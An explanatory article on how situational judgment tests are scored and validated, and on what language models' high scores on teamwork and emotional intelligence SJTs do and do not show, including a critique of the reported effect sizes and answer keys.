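# What situational judgment tests measure when a language model takes them

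## How situational judgment tests work and what validity means

A situational judgment test (SJT) presents a social or work situation with several possible responses and scores the test-taker's choice. Employers use SJTs to screen job applicants, medical schools use them in admissions, and psychologists use them to study skills such as teamwork and handling emotions. Researchers have recently given them to language models too, and the models now outscore the average person on several. Nearly all the evidence on what an SJT score means comes from human test-takers, so this section starts with them.

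*Situational judgment tests* (Whetzel and McDaniel, 2009) traces the method to a US civil service examination of 1873, in which would-be trade-mark examiners had to write, in their own words, what they would do with a bank's application. The first widely used test with ready-made options was probably part of the George Washington Social Intelligence Test in the 1920s, and by 1937 reviewers were complaining that its scores hardly correlated with other measures of social skill. Interest revived in 1990, when the psychologist Stephan Motowidlo and two colleagues proposed written scenarios as a "low-fidelity simulation" of a manager's job, much cheaper than having candidates act out the work.

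### Items, instructions and keys

The Situational Test of Emotion Management has 44 short items. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) includes one of them in full. In it, Surbhi starts a new job where he knows nobody and finds that none of his colleagues is especially friendly. The test-taker picks the most effective of four actions: have fun with his own friends after hours, concentrate on doing the work well, make an effort to talk to people and be friendly, or leave for a job with a better atmosphere.

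Psychologists call the description of Surbhi's predicament the stem (unrelated to the test's abbreviation, STEM) and the four actions the response options. The score is the proportion of items on which the chosen option matches the answer key. Someone choosing at random would get about a quarter of the items right.

In the simplest format, test-takers pick one option. In the emotion-regulation part of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), they pick two of four thoughts. Two are adaptive, such as putting the matter into perspective, and two are maladaptive, such as blaming oneself. Each adaptive pick earns half a point, so random picking averages 0.5, compared with 0.25 on a test where people pick one of four options and only one is correct. The same percentage on two SJTs can therefore represent quite different performances. In other tests, people mark both the best and the worst option,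 or rate every option for effectiveness. In a single-response SJT, the test-taker reads about one action that somebody took and rates how effective it was.

The instructions also vary. Under a knowledge instruction, test-takers report which response is best, or what one *should* do. Under a behavioral-tendency instruction, they report what they *would* do. Scoring can blur this difference. In one GECo item, a dismissed colleague bursts into tears ten minutes before the test-taker's next meeting. People choose what they would most likely do, but the scorer then marks the choice right or wrong. If the credited answer is to stay and listen, someone who knows this is the best response but admits he would leave for the meeting loses the point, just like someone who doesn't know it.

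Few of these situations have an answer that can be looked up, so someone has to decide which response earns credit. Experts decided for the Surbhi item, but test designers can also use a theory. The GECo's emotion-management options correspond to five styles of handling conflict (accommodation, collaboration, compromise, competing and avoidance), and conflict management theory specifies the circumstances that call for each. The designers made each style correct in four of the 20 items, so a person who always collaborates scores 20 percent, the same as chance. Keys can also be based on majority opinion, and such a consensus key gives each option credit according to the share of people who choose it. Whetzel and McDaniel also describe empirical keys, which give credit according to how each answer relates to an outcome such as supervisors' ratings. They note that different keys for one test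 can lead to different estimates of its validity.

### A worked example

In the Teamwork Situational Judgment Test (SJT-TW), which Thomas Gatzka and Judith Volmer published in German in 2017, test-takers pick the best and worst options for each situation. *English Translation of the SJT-TW* (Freudenstein, Remmert and colleagues, 2020) describes the scoring. The test has 12 situations with four options each, and the key names one best and one worst option per situation. Test-takers earn a point for each pick that matches the key and lose a point each time they call the worst option best or the best option worst. Every other pick scores 0.

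In the practice item from the instructions, a team faces a task unlike any it has done before, and parts of the task will probably change. The sample answers mark "assign the work as needed in regular meetings" as best and "keep some members off the task so that they stay flexible" as worst. Suppose the scoring key agrees (the test's publishers release the real key only to people who sign a data agreement). A test-taker who gives both of these answers gets +2. Someone who picks the regular meetings as best but picks having a supervisor hand out the work as worst gets +1. Someone who picks the supervisor as best and the regular meetings as worst gets −1, and someone who swaps the key's best and worst answers gets −2. Over 12 situations, the total can range from −24 to +24.

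Random picking averages 0 on this scale. Of the four options, one is the best, one is the worst and two are neither, so a random "best" pick earns +1 a quarter of the time, −1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. A random "worst" pick has the same odds, so the total over 24 picks also averages 0.

Individual random test-takers will vary around that average. There are 12 ways to pick a best and a different worst from four options. One of them scores +2, one −2, four +1, four −1 and two 0. That gives a variance of 16/12 per situation and 16 for the whole test, so the standard deviation is 4 points. About 95 percent of random test-takers would score between −8 and +8. A total of 6 is therefore weak evidence of anything, whether a person or a model produced it.

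People do not score very well either. Freudenstein and colleagues gave a shortened English version to 20 Americans. Only picks for the best option counted, so totals could range from −12 to +12, and the average was 2.80. One item concerns a competent, reliable colleague whose work has suddenly declined, reportedly because of personal problems. Its mean score was −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.41. With 20 people, only one pattern of answers fits those two numbers: four people chose the option that the key marks as worst, and nobody chose the one it marks as best. The small sample or the translation could explain this result, or the key may be debatable.

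### A method, with many possible targets

The format of an SJT doesn't determine what its total score measures. Psychologists call the attribute a test is meant to measure a construct. Constructs, such as emotion management or teamwork, can't be observed directly. Whetzel and McDaniel argue that an SJT is a method, like a job interview, and not a construct. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, make the same distinction. Test developers have designed SJTs to measure teamwork, integrity, leadership and cross-cultural social intelligence, among other things.

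A method can also measure several things at once, whether or not that is intended. Whetzel and McDaniel give an item about an employee who may miss a deadline, with nine options, one of which is to update the supervisor and voice the concern. A test-taker might rate that option highly because she is intelligent and sees that it will work, or because she is conscientious and would normally do it, and her score would be the same either way. Researchers use factor analysis to look for clusters of items whose scores rise and fall together. Items in personality questionnaires typically cluster into the traits the questionnaires were built around, while SJT items seldom form clusters that can be interpreted.

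This has left researchers without an agreed explanation of why the tests predict outcomes. In *Situational Judgment Tests*, Lievens and Motowidlo (2015) repeat another psychologist's gibe that SJTs are "psychometric alchemy". They propose that SJTs mostly measure general domain knowledge, meaning knowledge of which kinds of behavior usually work. Researchers disagree about whether the particular situation matters much to the answer.

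### Validity, and what SJTs predict

The US professional standards for testing define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. The same score might be interpreted to mean that a student knows how to calm an angry customer or that the student will do well in a customer-service job, and each interpretation needs its own support. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct. Criterion validity is the degree to which the score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as a supervisor's rating of someone's teamwork. Researchers usually express criterion validity as a correlation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in people's outcomes that is associated with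 variation in their scores.

The standard estimate comes from a 2007 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Michael McDaniel and colleagues. Across 118 correlations and 24,756 people, SJT scores correlated .20 with job performance, or .26 after statistical correction. An earlier meta-analysis, from 2001, found .34. Statistical corrections estimate what the correlation would have been with cleaner data, and they can be wrong. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds on the discovery of flaws in how earlier meta-analyses of hiring tools had corrected for range restriction, the narrowing of scores when a sample contains only people who have already been selected. The uncorrected .20 is probably the safer number, and it means that SJT scores account for about 4 percent of the variance in job performance.

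Newer evidence gives about the same estimate. In *The Validity of Single-Response Situational Judgment Tests*, Martín-Raugh, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) pooled 20 results covering 3,685 people and found that scores correlated with job performance at .18 uncorrected and .20 corrected. Most of those studies took place in laboratories with little at stake for the participants.

A correlation of .20 is useful to an employer ranking a thousand applicants, but it gives very little information about any one of them. Other tests also capture much of what an SJT predicts. In the 2007 data, adding an SJT with knowledge instructions to a test of cognitive ability raised the correlation with job performance from .25 to .28. Adding an SJT to a battery that measured both cognitive ability and the Big Five personality traits raised the correlation by only .01 to .02, although Whetzel and McDaniel point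 out that few predictors add anything to a battery that large.

Individual tests vary a good deal around these averages. Whetzel and McDaniel report a study in which medical-school candidates took an SJT on interpersonal and communication skills, some on video and some in writing. The content was the same, but scores on the video version correlated .34 with later interpersonal performance and scores on the written version .08. A particular written SJT may therefore not reach the pooled figure. The German SJT-TW predicted supervisors' ratings of teamwork, but Freudenstein and colleagues state that no validity evidence exists for their English translation and advise against using it outside research.

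The validation studies mostly tested current employees, and the researchers commonly told them that the results would not affect their careers. Job applicants have much more reason to present themselves well, so the findings may not hold for them.

### Ability, personality and the two instructions

Correlations with other tests offer some evidence about which constructs an SJT measures. McDaniel and colleagues examined how SJT scores correlate with measures of cognitive ability and the Big Five in two analyses. The first covered all available studies. Tests with knowledge instructions might contain different items from tests with behavioral-tendency instructions, so the second analysis used eight results from studies that changed only the instruction and kept the items the same.

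| Correlation of SJT score with | All studies, "should do" | All studies, "would do" | Same items, "should do" | Same items, "would do" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | .32 | .17 | .28 | .17 |
| Agreeableness | .17 | .33 | .14 | .20 |
| Conscientiousness | .21 | .30 | .21 | .33 |
| Emotional stability | .10 | .31 | .02 | .13 |
| Extraversion | .14 | .07 | .02 | .07 |
| Openness to experience | .12 | .09 | .05 | .10 |

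The same-items columns are more informative. Scores correlate more strongly with cognitive ability when people report what one should do, and with personality, especially conscientiousness, when they report what they would do. So changing one line of the instructions somewhat changes what the test measures. None of the correlations is high, though, and an SJT is clearly not just an intelligence test or a personality questionnaire.

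The two instructions roughly match an older distinction between maximum performance, the best a person can do when trying, and typical performance, what the person usually does. A driving test measures maximum performance, while a year of dashcam footage of the same driver would show typical performance. Krumm, Lievens and colleagues explain in *How “Situational” Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?* that a knowledge instruction makes an SJT more like a knowledge test, and so a measure of maximum performance, while a behavioral-tendency instruction moves it toward typical performance. It still falls short of measuring typical performance because it records what people say they would do, not what they are observed doing.

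How differently people answer "would do" and "should do" questions seems to depend on the stakes. *Effects of response instructions on situational judgment test performance* covers 946 medical residents, who took an SJT for their own development, and 275 applicants for residency places. Scores were lower under "would do" than under "should do", as expected if people don't always do what they know is best, and applicants scored higher than residents. In *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity*, researchers randomly gave 2,184 candidates for medical college one of the two instructions. The instruction made no meaningful difference to scores, contrary to earlier low-stakes research. This may be because candidates who want a place answer "what would you do?" with what they should do, which is a form of faking.

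### Reliability

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement: whether a test would put people in much the same order if they took it again, or took another version of it. The most common index is Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how strongly the items of a test go together. For a test with k items,

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores).

If answers to different items were unrelated, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the item variances and alpha would be 0. The more the items rise and fall together, the more the totals spread out and the closer alpha gets to 1. In the small English trial of the SJT-TW, the 12 item variances add up to about 4.77 and the totals have a variance of about 9.12, so alpha is 12/11 × (1 − 4.77/9.12), or .52. Gatzka and Volmer had found an alpha of .44 in their sample of employees. Freudenstein and colleagues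 call their own value insufficient but typical of SJTs. Krumm and colleagues found split-half reliabilities of around .50 on a commercial teamwork SJT with 35 items. Split-half reliability is a related index that compares one half of the items with the other. Single-response SJTs have a higher average alpha, .82, though Martín-Raugh and colleagues found values as low as .37.

Whetzel and McDaniel think alpha is unsuitable here because it presupposes that all the items measure one thing. Most SJTs measure several, so a low alpha may reflect that mixture more than random error. They recommend testing people twice, which researchers rarely do, or giving them parallel forms, which are hard to write. In research with parallel forms, medical-school candidates who had failed an admission test took a second version. When its interpersonal items came from the same general domain but were not matched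 more closely, scores on the two versions correlated only .34, even after correction. The correlation was .68 when the developers matched the items so closely that only wording and grammar differed, about the same as for a test of general mental ability among similar candidates. Doing well on one set of interpersonal situations apparently predicts only loosely how well someone will do on another.

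### Language models as test-takers

A language model is a program that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the software selects a token and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the answer is complete. Training on prediction alone produces a program that can continue any document. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its output, which turns it into an assistant with a recognizable manner and set of values. Because the software usually selects tokens partly at random, the same model can answer the same item differently on its next run (one complete administration of the test). Schlegel and colleagues had six models take each of five tests ten times, in separate conversations, and averaged the results. Answers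 also depend on the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it responds, including the wording of the instruction, the order of the options, and any other items in the same message. Schlegel and colleagues pasted in as many items at once as the character limit allowed. Ten matching runs show that a model is consistent under one prompt, but they cannot establish reliability in the psychologist's sense, which is how well a test separates different test-takers.

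## The scores language models have obtained

Psychologists at the German Aerospace Center gave five chatbots an SJT that applicants for pilot jobs had taken during selection. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) reports that three of the chatbots outscored the applicants and the other two did about as well. Schlegel and colleagues found a more uniform gap on five tests of emotional intelligence, where six models averaged 81 percent correct and people averaged 56 percent.

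The teamwork comparison is fairly reliable. The emotional intelligence gap is probably real but smaller than reported, and the human and model scores on one of the five tests may be on different scales.

### Five chatbots and 276 pilot applicants

Mittelstädt and colleagues gave the SJT-TW, the 12-situation teamwork test with totals from −24 to +24, in German to five freely available chatbots: Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, Microsoft Copilot, and an assistant from the search company you.com. After each situation, the researchers asked which actions one should and should not take. Some chatbots hedged or named two options, but they always picked one best and one worst action when reminded to. Each chatbot took the test ten times, in a new conversation each time, once in the original order and nine times in shuffled orders.

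| Test-taker | Mean score | Standard deviation | Distance from applicants' mean, in applicants' standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 | 0.66 | +1.6 |
| Copilot | 17.5 | 1.36 | +1.0 |
| you.com | 16.8 | 1.40 | +0.8 |
| ChatGPT | 14.5 | 0.81 | +0.1 |
| 276 pilot applicants | 14.2 | 3.27 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.9 | 1.14 | −0.1 |

In the third column, the applicants' standard deviation of 3.27 measures how much people differ from one another, while a chatbot's measures how much its own score varies between runs. The applicants' figure is therefore the one to use when judging how unusual a chatbot's score would be for a person. Claude's lead was 19.4 − 14.2 = 5.2 points, or about five more matches with the key in 24 picks. That is about 1.6 of the applicants' standard deviations (5.2/3.27). On a normal curve, about 6 percent of people would score higher than Claude,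 or roughly 15 of the 276 applicants. This estimate is rough because the applicants' scores did not quite follow a normal curve, but it fits the researchers' remark that only the most proficient people came close to Claude.

The chatbots' wrong answers were usually close to the key. Across all five chatbots, 70 percent of picks matched the key, 19 percent went to the option the experts had placed next, and 1 percent went to the opposite end. On one question, no chatbot picked the "best" answer in any run. The chatbots also agreed with the experts on much more than the top pick. When they rated each option's effectiveness from 1 to 10, their average ratings correlated between .78 and .87 with those of the 109 experts behind the key.

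The chatbots' answers varied more between runs than their average scores suggest. Fleiss' kappa, an index of agreement on which 1 means identical answers in every run, was .93 for Claude but .75 for Gemini. Gemini and you.com each rated at least one option the best in one run and the worst in another. Someone who asks such a chatbot for advice only once could therefore get bad advice.

The 276 human applicants were 18 to 29 years old, with a mean age of 21.5; 239 were men, and all had at least a high school diploma. They took the test as part of a real selection procedure, so they had good reason to look for the credited answers, and the instruction told them to say what one should do. People and chatbots were therefore attempting much the same task. Mittelstädt and colleagues expect such a group to do better than the general public, which would make the comparison harder for the chatbots.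 That seems right about the mean, but a selected group also tends to have a narrower spread of scores, which makes the same 5.2-point lead look larger when it is expressed in standard deviations.

The applicants were also young, and few can have had much experience running a team. The experts who set the key averaged 50 years of age and nearly 16 years as team-development consultants. Experienced managers might score closer to Claude than the applicants did, but the study didn't include a group of them.

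The choice of 12 situations adds further uncertainty. Repeating the test ten times averages out the randomness in a chatbot's answers, but it doesn't add any situations. For people, Cronbach's alpha on this test has ranged from .44 to .67. That puts the standard error of an applicant's score between 1.9 and 2.4 points, using the usual formula of the standard deviation times √(1 − alpha). A person's total would typically move by about that much on an equivalent set of situations. Claude's might too, but ten runs on the same situations can't show by how much.

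### Six models and five emotional intelligence tests

Schlegel and colleagues tested six models in December 2024 and January 2025: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The models' average scores across the five tests ranged from 76 percent (Gemini) to 84 percent (ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek), and every model scored above the human average on every test.

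The headline score of 81 percent combines two kinds of test. Only three of the five tests concern what to do or think in a situation: the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) and the two parts of the GECo on regulating one's own emotions and managing other people's. In the other two, test-takers name emotions. On the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), for instance, they choose what Alfonso most likely feels when an unpleasant supervisor leaves his workplace. On the GEMOK-Blends, they read a longer story and choose the pair of emotions that fits it best. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) cautions that naming the right emotion on the STEU does not show whether any resulting action would help or harm.

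| Test | Random picking | People in original studies, mean (SD) | Six models, mean | Lowest and highest model | Models' lead in human SDs | People in Schlegel and colleagues' own samples, mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | .25 | .52 (.07) | .78 | .75–.83 | 3.7 | .69 (.14), short form |
| STEU | .20 | .60 (.13) | .78 | .72–.85 | 1.4 | .63 (.13), short form |
| GEMOK-Blends | .20 | .67 (.18) | .85 | .80–.90 | 1.0 | .68 (.14) |
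| GECo, own emotions | .50 | .56 (.11) | .86 | .78–.92 | 2.7 | .54 (.12) |
| GECo, others' emotions | .20 | .45 (.18) | .75 | .67–.85 | 1.7 | .54 (.15) |

The 56 percent for people is an average over earlier validation studies. The participants were Australian undergraduates (112 for the STEM and 200 for the STEU), 180 workers on the online platform MTurk, and 149 students and university staff. They were research volunteers, and presumably little depended on their scores, so they had far less reason than a pilot applicant to work out which answer would earn the point.

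The difference in stakes probably matters most on the GECo, which asks people what they would think or do. On the part about their own emotions, university students averaged .56, hardly better than random picking. Students presumably have some idea whether self-blame is a good way to cope with a setback, so some of them probably knew the better answer and admitted that they would blame themselves anyway. Schlegel and colleagues gave the models the original instructions, which they summarize as "to choose the correct response option". If the models were in effect looking for correct answers while the people described themselves, the 30-point gap on this test partly compares what the models know with what people admit they would do.

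The same study also reports a second, higher set of human scores. To compare the original tests with new versions that ChatGPT-4 had written, the researchers recruited 467 native English speakers in the US and UK through the research platform Prolific, roughly 90 to 100 per test. These participants averaged 62 percent on the originals. The researchers had removed people who rushed, failed attention checks or scored extremely low, which would raise the average a little. The models lead this group by 19 points, down from 25. On the GECo test of managing others' emotions, the lead drops from 30 points to 21. The largest change is on the STEM, where the human average rises from .52 to .69.

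### Sixty runs are not sixty participants

Schlegel and colleagues also report an effect size of d = 4.08 for the STEM. Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. If two groups of people differed by d = 4, hardly anyone in the lower group would reach the average of the higher one.

The analysis treats ten runs of each of six models as 60 participants. Pooling the models' standard deviation of .05 with the 112 students' .07 gives about .064, and (.78 − .52)/.064 is about 4.08. The test statistic, t(170) = 25.5, has 60 + 112 − 2 = 170 degrees of freedom.

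Ten runs of one model are not ten independent test-takers. In the extreme case, DeepSeek's ten runs on the GEMOK-Blends all produced the same score, so the last nine added nothing to the estimate of its average. The six models are also less independent of one another than six unrelated people would be. Their answers agreed closely across all five tests, with an intraclass correlation of .88 (1 would be perfect agreement), and OpenAI made at least two of the models.

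Counting each model once, with its average as its score, reduces the t statistic on the STEM from 25.5 to about 9. That would still be overwhelming evidence that these models and those students differ, but the inflated sample size makes the estimate look much more precise than it is. It also leaves d without a clear meaning, because the pooled standard deviation mixes differences between people with random variation in software.

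Mittelstädt and colleagues also compared runs with people, but they analyzed each chatbot separately. Their tests support the claim that Claude's average under that prompt was higher than the applicants' average, but not the same claim about language models in general, since two of the five chatbots scored level with the applicants.

It is simpler to treat each model as one test-taker and locate its average in the human distribution, as the two tables above do. By this method, the models' combined average is between 1.0 and 2.7 human standard deviations above the human mean on four of the five emotional intelligence tests. On the STEM it is still 3.7 above, so counting each run as a separate person explains little of the very large effect on that test. Most of the effect comes from the human scores, which have a low mean (.52) and an unusually small standard deviation (.07).

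### Was the human STEM average on the same scale?

Schlegel and colleagues took these figures from a 2008 study by the test's developers, Carolyn MacCann and Richard Roberts. Schlegel's team describes the STEM as giving one point for a correct answer and none for an incorrect one, and scored the models that way. Other researchers have scored the test differently. In *Measurement of ability emotional intelligence* (Austin, 2010), 239 British students averaged 109.45 on the same 44 items, which cannot be a count of correct answers. The scoring used weights based on experts' assessments of the response options, so a second-best choice could still earn some credit. *Emotional intelligence and emotion information processing* also used expert weights, for the 18-item short form.

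The test has had several scoring methods from the start. MacCann developed it in her 2006 thesis, *New Approaches to Measuring Emotional Intelligence*, which describes two expert panels, of 12 and 6 people, and a separate scoring system based on research into coping. The test also has two formats, in which people either choose one option or rate them all.

A score of .52 would mean something different if the answer options were weighted. Suppose the best option on an item is worth .7 because the experts did not fully agree, and the next best is worth .2. Someone who chose the best option every time would average .7 on such items, so an average of .52 would be a good performance. It could not be compared with a model's score of 78 percent correct.

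The published numbers give some reason to suspect this. Austin quotes an alpha of .68 for the STEM in the first of MacCann and Roberts's two studies, the one that supplied the .52. Alpha, the standard deviation and the number of items together determine how much people's scores varied on the average item. A standard deviation of .07 on 44 items is about 3.1 items, or a variance of about 9.5. With an alpha of .68, the item variances must then add up to about 3.2, or .07 per item. If a fraction p of people get a right-or-wrong item correct, its variance is p(1 − p), which equals .07 only when about 92 percent of people are right or about 92 percent are wrong. To average 52 percent overall, the test would need roughly equal numbers of items that nearly everyone passes and items that nearly everyone fails, which is possible but would be very strange. Weighted scores are a simpler explanation,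 since people's scores on an item vary less when wrong answers earn partial credit. This evidence is circumstantial, and only the original scoring records could settle the question.

People do better in studies that definitely counted right and wrong answers. In *Self-Reported Levels of Personality Functioning from the Operationalized Psychodynamic Diagnosis (OPD) System*, participants got 63 percent on a 20-item German version, and Schlegel and colleagues' Prolific participants got 69 percent on the 18-item English one. Either short version might be easier than the full 44 items. But if the Prolific group's mean and standard deviation are more accurate, the models' lead on the STEM is about (.78 − .69)/.14, or 0.6 standard deviations, which is respectable but far smaller than d = 4.

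### Older and newer models

Newer models have since replaced all those in these two studies, and scores of this kind can become outdated quickly. In *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills*, GPT-4 correctly answered 75 percent of 40 social-science questions from a US medical question bank, while OpenAI's later model o1 correctly answered 97.5 percent. The question bank's users averaged 64 percent. These were exam questions rather than an SJT, but they also involve judgments about how to deal with people.

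SJT results for chatbots go back at least to 2023. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Situational Judgement Test* (Borchert, Hickman and colleagues, 2023) tested the February 2023 version of ChatGPT on the official practice paper for a national exam that final-year medical students in the UK then took. ChatGPT earned 929 of 1,217 marks, or 76 percent. It got full marks on only 7 of the 75 questions, but the exam gives partial credit for nearly correct answers. The score is now mainly of historical interest, and it cannot show whether ChatGPT did better or worse than the students, because the researchers had no student results for the same practice paper.

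Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Professionalism*, tested newer models on a similar exam paper, for UK doctors applying for specialty training. On April 24, 2026, they entered its 22 items into the free versions of six chatbots, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Scores ranged from 59 percent for Grok 4.1 to 71 percent for Gemini, with a mean of 66 percent. Random answers would earn about 27 percent.

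The models of 2026 scored lower than ChatGPT had three years earlier, but their ranking answers were marked more strictly. In half of Ahmed and colleagues' items, the chatbot had to rank four or five actions, and it earned a mark only for an action in exactly the right place. A chatbot that swaps two neighbors in a list of five therefore loses two of the five marks. The models averaged 57 percent on these items, about what a chatbot would get by making one such swap in every list. ChatGPT's 80 percent on ranking items in 2023 included credit for near misses.

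The multiple-choice items allow a fairer comparison. In both papers, each chatbot picked three actions from a longer list and earned equal credit for each correct pick. ChatGPT got 65 percent in 2023, and the 2026 models averaged 80 percent. This is only weak evidence of improvement, because the papers contain different questions for doctors at different stages, but the totals suggest a decline.

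Ahmed and colleagues ran each of the six models once and found no statistically significant difference between them. NHS England doesn't publish candidates' scores on the practice paper, so this study has no human comparison either. Its results also don't show what the strongest models could do in 2026, because the researchers deliberately used the free versions that candidates were most likely to consult, and newer models have appeared since.

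### From a score to a claim about the model

Suppose that a model really does outscore a suitable group of people. The usual next step is to call it socially or emotionally competent, which takes for granted several things that the score doesn't establish. The inference depends on four premises:

1. In people, the score reflects social or emotional competence.
2. The model's score was not produced by cues in the response options or by prior exposure to the test.
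3. The model's answers show how it would act.
4. What links score and competence in people also holds in models.

How many assumptions someone needs depends on what they want to claim. They need none to say that Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the judgments of 109 team consultants more often than young pilot applicants did, because that is the result itself.

The claim that Claude knows which actions tend to work when colleagues disagree goes further. It requires a limited form of the first premise, that people earn points by recognizing effective responses. It also requires the second, because a model could find the credited option from its length or from a remembered answer key without judging the situation. It doesn't require the third, since it's possible to know the best response and do something else. It requires only part of the fourth: the model's success would have to extend to situations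 outside the test, but the model could have the knowledge without reaching its answers the way people do.

Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the models' responses are "consistent with accurate knowledge" of emotions and how to regulate them. They treat whether a chatbot can truly convey empathy as a separate debate. They also suggest that such models could serve as emotionally intelligent agents in health care and customer service, which is a larger claim.

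Mittelstädt and colleagues suggest that chatbots could become social advisers, but an adviser has to compose a response in conversation rather than choose from four options. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that models good at one are good at the other. Lv, Chen and colleagues tested nine models in Chinese and English on objective items, such as recognizing hidden emotions and judging what is socially appropriate, and separately ranked their replies in emotional conversations through pairwise comparisons. GPT-5 had the second-highest objective average in both languages, at 63 and 54 percent, but its conversational replies ranked last in Chinese and eighth in English, often because it moved quickly to structured lists of solutions. Kimi K2 ranked first in English conversation with an objective average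 of only 47 percent.

A claim about character needs all four premises. Calling Claude a cooperative teammate means saying it has a stable tendency to do things like share information or help a struggling colleague. Even for people, an SJT score supports such a conclusion only weakly, because it correlates at about .20 with job performance. For a model, we must also assume that choosing the cooperative option predicts behaving cooperatively, and that the human correlation applies to something that learned from text and post-training instead of from growing up among other people.

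Mittelstädt and colleagues write that their results show only that language models may be able to recognize and recommend a suitable action, not that the models would behave in a socially competent way. They also consider it unclear whether findings about the tests' validity for people apply to chatbots, or whether a chatbot with a higher score would treat people with more empathy outside the test.

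## What the answer key rewards

An SJT score measures agreement with an answer key. Treating it as a measure of competence, even in people, assumes that the credited answers are better and that test-takers find them by judging the situation. The first assumption is probably right for most items, though experts, theories and majorities can be wrong about particular ones. The second is much more doubtful. When researchers deleted the situations from several SJTs and left only the response options, people still scored about three quarters as many points above chance as they would have with the situations included.

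### Experts, theories and majorities

The SJT-TW's key comes from 109 team consultants, who rated each option's effectiveness on a five-point scale. The option with the highest average became the best answer and the one with the lowest became the worst. A small difference in average rating can therefore decide whether an option earns a point or nothing. Suppose the ratings of any one option have a standard deviation of 1 and ratings of different options are unrelated. The difference between two options' averages then has a standard error of √(2/109), or about 0.14, so two options less than 0.3 apart could easily change places with another panel. With six experts, the size of one of the STEM's panels, the averages would have to differ by more than a full point for the order to be equally secure.

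The consultants also rated written descriptions of actions without seeing whether the actions worked, and people in one profession may share the same fashionable opinions. The SJT-TW's total score predicts supervisors' ratings of teamwork, which is some reassurance about the total but can't show that the key is right about any particular item.

Test designers can base the answer key on a theory instead of polling people. The STEU's key relies on appraisal theory, which holds that emotions follow from how people evaluate an event, including whether they wanted it and who or what caused it. When an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, something unwanted has ended without his doing anything, so the theory predicts relief. A key based on theory can credit an answer that few people give. But any mistakes in the theory also affect the scores, and the key rewards people who know the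 theory. A language model has probably processed more text about appraisal theory than almost any human test-taker.

The GECo's key for managing other people's emotions uses conflict management theory, which recommends different styles for different circumstances, such as avoidance when the issue is trivial and competing when an emergency calls for a quick decision. Test-takers who always choose the same style score no better than chance, so they have to notice which circumstances apply.

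An old objection to consensus keys is that they cannot credit someone who judges better than the majority. Suppose 60 percent of people choose option A and 25 percent choose option B, but B is better because of a detail that most people overlook. A consensus key gives 0.60 for choosing A and only 0.25 for choosing B. The top score goes to whoever picks the most popular answer on every item, and exceptionally perceptive people lose points on the items that should identify them.

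One of the two main replies from defenders of majority keys is that common opinion partly creates the social facts. Whether a remark is rude depends on how people take it, much as the meaning of a word depends on how people use it. This argument is convincing for etiquette but less so for whether an action will work, since most people could be wrong about what calms an angry customer.

The other reply is that individual errors cancel out in a large group. If 101 people choose between two options and each independently has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time. So the reply holds only for items where people are more likely to be right than wrong, and the objection was about items where most people share a misconception.

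In practice, expert and majority keys may often agree. On 21 of the SJT-TW's 24 picks, more than half of Mittelstädt and colleagues' 276 pilot applicants chose the same answer as the experts. A key based on the applicants' most popular answers would therefore have matched the expert key on at least those 21.

The choice of key could matter a lot for the other three picks. In Situation 2, colleagues are struggling with a task the test-taker has experience in. Only 26 percent of applicants chose the experts' best answer, but the chatbots chose it in 90 percent of runs. The expert key gives the chatbots a full point for that answer, while a consensus key based on the applicants would give them about a quarter of a point.

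### The question that every chatbot got wrong

Situation 9 is the opposite case. A team is setting objectives for each member for an upcoming task, and the options describe different kinds of objectives. In the English translation by Freudenstein and colleagues, they are:

- positive, clearly defined and easy to verify
- specific, challenging and agreed on by the whole team
- moderately difficult and comprehensible to everyone
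- easily attainable, with flexible timing

Fifty-nine percent of applicants chose the credited best answer, close to their average of 57 percent for "best" picks. The chatbots never chose it in their 50 runs, but they picked the credited worst answer in all 50, compared with 65 percent of applicants. So the chatbots must always have chosen one of the two middling options as best, and every run earned one of the two available points.

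The 50 runs are far from independent. Three of the five chatbots used, or probably used, GPT-4 models. When the chatbots rated the effectiveness of every option in the test, their average ratings correlated with one another at .81 to .98 (mean .90). Their mean correlation with the experts was .81. The chatbots seem to share some views that the experts don't hold, and situation 9 may be an example.

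The chatbots may be wrong, perhaps because experienced consultants know something about setting objectives that rarely gets written down. Or the chatbots may be following published research while the consultants rely on their own experience. Psychologists have long found that specific, difficult goals tend to improve performance more than easy or vague ones. If the consultants preferred a different option, a model that followed this research would lose the point every time. Outsiders can't check which option earns credit because the key isn't public.

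The experts' average ratings of the two answers may also have been nearly equal. In that case the chatbots' answer would be about as good as the credited one, and the lost point would mean very little. Readers can check by requesting the averages from one of the test's authors.

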